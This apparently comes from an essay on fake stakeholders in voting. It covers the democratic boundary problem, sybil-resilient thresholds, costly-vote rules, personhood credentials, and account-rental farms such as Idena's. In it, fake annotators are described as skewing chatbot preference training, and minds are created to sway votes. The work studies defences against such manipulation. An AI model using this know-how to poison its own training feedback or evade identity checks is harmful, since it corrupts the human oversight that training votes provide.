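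A society can make this harder by requiring more than one vote to admit someone, but a majority requirement still lets a narrow majority entrench itself. If 51 of 100 members admit 47 reliable supporters, together they have 98 of the 147 votes, exactly enough to pass changes that require a two-thirds majority.

Members may also refuse to admit those who ought to have a vote. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) observes that voters tend to resist extending the vote, as in nineteenth-century Britain, because each new voter dilutes their own power. Under this system, a digital mind with a strong claim to a vote would need approval from existing members, who would lose influence by admitting it.

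### Voting on who votes

Suppose 100 humans and 150 digital copies disagree about whether the copies should have standing. If only the humans vote, they exclude the copies by 100 to 0. If everyone votes, the copies win by 150 to 100. Each electorate votes to keep its own membership, so a vote can't settle the question until somebody decides who may take part.

Baum found this circularity in letting a system decide who has standing, and *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) finds it in democracies too. A referendum on who may vote would need a list of voters, and a referendum on that list would need another, without end.

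Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* uses Northern Ireland as a practical example of the boundary problem. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on the Good Friday Agreement. A traditional unionist might have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have regarded those boundaries as arbitrary. Both could sincerely want to settle the matter democratically.

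A designer might try to avoid the problem with a two-stage system that first asks people alive today what kinds of beings should count, then counts every being of those kinds, whether or not it is currently alive. Killing an opponent would not remove that person from the final list. But someone could still manipulate the result by killing or creating people before the first vote, which decides what kinds of beings count.

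Goodin looks for a principle that could define the electorate without a vote. A natural candidate is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects, but whom it affects depends on what the voters decide, so we can't use its actual effects to choose the voters. Goodin therefore considers including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Since this is impractical, he suggests that international law could instead compensate people for the effects of decisions they had no vote in.

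Manufacturers could exploit either version. Minds built to want a dam would have an interest in any decision about it. If people who lost a decision received compensation instead of a vote, someone could build minds that would be bitterly disappointed by the decision, then collect the money on their behalf.

Arrhenius rejects the conclusion of the political theorists Frederick Whelan and Robert Dahl that democratic theory cannot determine who belongs in the electorate. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. The method needs a list of voters before it can start, but the ideal can help us judge which list is right. This stops the regress of votes about who may vote, because a moral argument can justify the list without an earlier vote. But the humans and the copies may still disagree about which distribution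 is fair, and someone would have to choose between their arguments without a vote.

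## How many false stakeholders can a decision tolerate?

A system has to make decisions even while people dispute who belongs on its list of stakeholders, and some of those listed may be sybils, the computer science term for fake or duplicate identities. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) assume that nobody will ever find all the sybils, and ask what a group can safely decide anyway. They limit the damage by favouring the status quo over every other option, whereas a false-name-proof rule makes extra votes useless.

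Their approach requires a voting rule to be both safe and live. A rule is safe if it replaces the status quo only with something that a majority of genuine voters prefer. It is live if the genuine voters can still replace the status quo, however the fake voters vote. Safety alone is of little use, because a rule that never changes anything is safe.

### The one-third bound

Suppose a proposal competes with the status quo, and a share s of the votes are fake. The worst case for safety is that every fake supports the proposal. Genuine voters cast the remaining 1 − s of the votes, so the proposal is certain to have a genuine majority only if its share of all the votes is more than

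s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2

No lower threshold is safe, because the fakes and slightly less than half of the genuine voters could reach it together.

The worst case for liveness is that every fake opposes the proposal. Even if every genuine voter supports it, the proposal then gets only 1 − s of the votes, which is more than 1/2 + s/2 only if s is below 1/3.

With 100 votes, 20 of them fake, the proposal needs more than 60 to pass. If it gets 61, including all 20 fake votes, then 41 of the 80 genuine voters supported it, which is a majority. If all the fake votes go against it, it needs 61 of the 80 genuine voters, or 76%.

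| Share of fakes | Proposal needs more than | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | More than 50% |
| 6% | 53% | More than 56% |
| 10% | 55% | More than 61% |
| 20% | 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | 65% | More than 93% |
| 41% | 70.5% | Impossible |

The 6% and 41% rows match the shares of respondents on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, respectively, who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests for AI agents. If everyone who failed was fake, a vote on Prolific would need only a slightly larger majority than usual. On Mechanical Turk, the genuine respondents couldn't change anything unless some of the fakes voted with them.

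The rule stays safe when s is above one third because the fakes still cannot force a change, although they can block every change. Conitzer's impossibility result does not apply because the rule is not neutral and lets fakes gain something.

The rule makes it harder for fakes to change the option in force but easier for them to keep it there. In an earlier example, 60 annotators preferred answer A, 40 preferred B, and someone registered 40 fakes for B. The threshold for a change is half of the genuine votes plus all of the fake ones, which is 50 + 40 = 90. If the chatbot already gives A, the fakes fail, because B has only 80 votes. If it already gives B, the fakes succeed, because A has only 60. Ten fakes would be enough to keep B in place, compared with 20 under simple majority.

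### Adding votes for the status quo

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same threshold by adding virtual votes. The designer adds s × n votes for the status quo to the n votes cast, one to cancel each possible fake, and then uses simple majority. If 20 of 100 votes may be fake, the designer adds 20, so the proposal again needs more than 60 of the 120 votes.

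The method also works for choosing a point on a line. Suppose a chatbot's caution is set at 3, and it receives five votes, at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, of which at most one is fake. The ordinary median is 6. With one virtual vote added at 3, the two middle votes are 4 and 6, and the rule picks the one closer to the status quo, so the setting moves to 4. The false-name-proof rule described earlier would add four virtual votes and leave the setting at 3. Knowing that at most one vote is fake therefore lets the group make a change that protecting against any number of fake votes would prevent.

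Virtual votes can fail under plurality when there are several proposals. Suppose 40 genuine voters want P, 39 want Q, and 21 fakes also vote for Q. Q gets 60 votes and the status quo gets 21 virtual ones, so Q wins even though P has more genuine support. Meir and colleagues instead require the supermajority directly. Q then needs more than 60.5 votes and falls short, so the status quo stays, although nobody voted for it.

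### When genuine voters stay home

These calculations assume that every genuine stakeholder votes. Suppose the list has 100 names, 20 of them fake, and 20 of the 80 genuine people don't vote. Those 20 might all oppose the proposal, so it needs more than 40 genuine votes to be sure of a majority among all 80. Since 20 of the votes in favor might be fake, it needs more than 60 in total. Only 60 genuine people are voting, so the fake stakeholders can block any proposal, even one that all 60 support.

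If a share μ of the names on the list are genuine people who abstain, Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can be both safe and live only if

3s + 2μ < 1

If the people who abstain have the same mix of opinions as those who vote, the condition is less strict. It becomes 3s + μ < 1, which means that fewer than a third of the votes cast are fake.

Turnout can be very low. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on part of the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. Under the stricter condition, no rule could make such a vote both safe and live, even with no fakes. Under the weaker condition, 1,600 fakes among the 4,800 votes would be enough to block any change. A developer that trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes probably has a similar problem, since most users may never rate an answer.

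### What is the status quo for a model in training?

Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the status quo as an option. Otherwise, whoever draws up the ballot can abolish it without asking anyone. In their example, a country emerging from dictatorship votes on its first constitution, and the status quo is to have no constitution. If the voters prefer that to the draft, the drafters can propose a better one.

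For a chatbot that people already use, the natural status quo is its current behaviour, and each round of training is a proposal to change it. A new chatbot has no current behaviour, so the closest equivalent to having no constitution would be to keep it unreleased. But a company that has paid to build it will probably want a different default.

The developer could add virtual votes for the base policy, an obvious choice because it already gives each answer some probability. Those probabilities come from text that the developer chose and nobody voted on, so the virtual votes would protect whatever habits the base policy picked up from that text. The protection would be stronger the more fakes the developer feared.

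The usual penalty for drifting from the base policy is a poor substitute for virtual votes because it does not grow with the number of fakes. In the 60/40 example, the 40 fakes for B cut the probability of A to 0.19 when β was 5. If A is the current answer, the developer could add 40 virtual comparisons in its favour. A would then lead 100 to 80, and its probability would rise to 0.75. This works when the developer can count the votes on a question, but a reward model also scores answers to questions that no annotator has judged.

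Favouring the status quo can also entrench a mistake. If the developer underestimates the number of fakes and a bad change passes, that change becomes the new status quo. With 20 fakes among 100 voters, reversing it then takes 61 votes.

### When nobody knows how many fakes there are

To set the threshold, the designer needs an upper bound on s. Shahaf and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of voters, checking whether each is genuine, for example by looking at their Facebook profile, and adding a margin for sampling error. This was reasonable in 2019, but AI can now produce a convincing profile in moments.

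A larger sample doesn't help if the check misses fakes. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are fake and the check detects only half of them. The designer therefore assumes 10% are fake and sets the threshold at more than 55 votes. The 20 fakes and 36 of the 80 genuine voters can pass a change that 55% of genuine voters oppose.

If the designer has no upper bound on the share of false stakeholders, the threshold approaches 100%, and only the unanimity rule from earlier is safe. Even an accurate estimate of that share may be little help. In the net neutrality consultation, about four in five comments were fake, so the threshold would have been 90%, which the genuine commenters could not have reached on their own.

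### Putting a price on extra votes

A designer who can't count the fake stakeholders may still be able to make them expensive to create. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) gives each voter one free vote and charges c for each extra one. The cost c is a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter, so if c is 0.1, ten extra votes cost as much as the voter could gain.

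For two options, they find the best rule that treats both options alike, satisfies participation and never makes an extra vote worth buying. If everyone votes for the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the option with more votes wins with probability

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes)

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises this probability by at most c, so it never gains more than it costs. No such rule can respond more strongly to the votes. A tie must give each option an even chance, and if the next vote added more than c, someone would buy it.

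This rule doesn't protect against voters who share the cost. If 70 people want A and one extra vote for A costs c, each of them pays only c/70. Wagman and Conitzer therefore work out a second rule that is immune to such groups, in which each vote has less effect when the option has more supporters. For 70 votes against 30, the probability that the majority wins is:

| Cost of an extra vote, c | Rule for manipulators who act alone | Rule for groups that share costs |
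| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100% | 58.6% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 50.9% |
| 0.001 | 54% | 50.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Under the first rule, the probability that the majority wins approaches 100% as the electorate grows. This is because the rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c) votes, which is five votes if c is 0.1, and such close results become rare with many voters. The rule performs much better than the rules for free extra votes.

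The second rule doesn't improve in the same way. In a very large electorate, if c is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters prefer A, it chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time. Groups that share costs are plausible, since companies that want the same result could easily fund the fakes together.

An extra account also has to cost a lot relative to what the most interested voter stands to gain. The rule is false-name-proof only if c is no higher than any voter's actual cost, so one voter with a great deal at stake can make everybody's vote count for less. Suppose an extra account costs $30 and one voter is a company that would gain $30 million by winning. Then c can be at most one in a million. The first rule would need a lead of at least 500,000 votes to make the majority certain to win, and 70 votes against 30 would be practically a coin flip.

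If the designer keeps an ordinary voting rule, anyone who can cast enough extra votes can decide the result. Wagman and Conitzer give the example of having to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from bots, to cast each extra vote. AI systems can now solve many of these puzzles, so an extra vote takes almost no effort.

### Checking that each voter is a person

A stronger check could make extra identities scarce. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing which person. It relies on AI systems being unable to appear in the physical world as a human or to break modern cryptography.

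To enrol, a person provides evidence with an offline component, such as a passport or a visit to an office. The issuer checks that the person doesn't already have one of its credentials. When the person signs up for a service, a cryptographic proof shows that the credential is valid but reveals nothing else. The person has a different pseudonym at each service, so a service can recognise a second sign-up without learning who the person is.

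A person can hold only one credential from each issuer, but can use several issuers. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution controls who can take part online, but this weakens the protection for voting because one person can vote more than once. Suppose a service accepts credentials from three issuers, and a quarter of the people use all three while the rest use one. A hundred people then cast 150 votes, and a third of those are duplicates, which is enough to block any change.

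In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta, one of Adler's co-authors, compares the kinds of evidence that existing systems use.

| Evidence | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- |
| Body, such as an iris or fingerprint | Some people can't be scanned, and nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint |
| Government documents | The system still depends on the state |
| Other people who vouch for you | Hard to do on a large scale, and newcomers and isolated people may have nobody to vouch for them |
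| A trusted device | Proves that the device is genuine, not that its user is human |

Systems can combine credentials from trusted issuers with vouching between people, as *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does.

People who can't get a credential have the same effect on a vote as people who abstain, and they are probably not a random sample. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A strict check may therefore reduce s but increase μ.

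### Real people with someone else's vote

World, formerly Worldcoin, is probably the best-known issuer. Its spherical device, the Orb, scans a person's iris and creates a credential called World ID (Fortune, 2025). Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists new partners such as Zoom and Tinder, but also bans or regulatory action in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and several other places. By June 2026, the company behind World planned to shrink in most of its markets and focus on business customers, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. World is therefore unlikely to be the basis for a worldwide list of stakeholders any time soon.

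World ID also had a black market before its official launch. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* cites reports that people in China were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. The company replied that the main problem was people selling IDs they had already verified, but that distinction makes little difference for voting. At $30 each, the 41 extra votes in the earlier plurality example would cost $1,230.

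The best-documented failure is Idena, a blockchain network founded in 2019 on the principle of one person, one vote. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes what happened; Nikulin co-founded the network. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. Bots couldn't solve them at the time, and almost nobody could work fast enough to keep more than two or three accounts.

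Idena also discouraged members from selling their accounts. It locked up 20% of each member's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A buyer could never be sure that the seller wouldn't withdraw the locked earnings after the sale.

People rented out their accounts instead. Operators paid them between $2 and $14 per session to keep passing the test and hand over control of the account. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled about 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Some of these pools of accounts were cooperatives, but Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most were not. If the 23 operators had voted together, they would have exceeded the one-third bound, even though nearly every account had a different human behind it.

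Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" wherever people can secretly lend their credentials. They recommend regular re-authentication, but Idena re-authenticated its members every few weeks and the operators paid them to turn up. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) also warns that identity checks are vulnerable to theft and coercion. A check can confirm that a person exists without showing whose preferences their vote expresses.

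### Created beings pass the check

Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and take no position on whether an AI system could be a person in the moral sense. Their credential would therefore exclude every digital mind, whether or not someone made it to sway a vote. It would also accept every human born under a policy meant to keep one group in the majority, once they reached voting age.

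If digital minds have standing, the designer needs a different check. It might test whether each mind is separate from the others, has only one vote and sincerely holds the preference it reports. But if 100 people oppose a dam and a company creates 101 minds that really want it, all 101 would pass this test.

The supermajority rule still leaves the designer to decide whether these minds count toward s. If they don't, s is zero and the dam wins by 101 to 100. If they do, the dam needs more than 151 votes and fails. But the 100 people can't reach that threshold either, so the minds can block any change the people want, and even fifty minds would be enough to do this.

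Examining the minds more closely wouldn't help the designer choose, because the choice depends on why the company made them, and the minds may not know.
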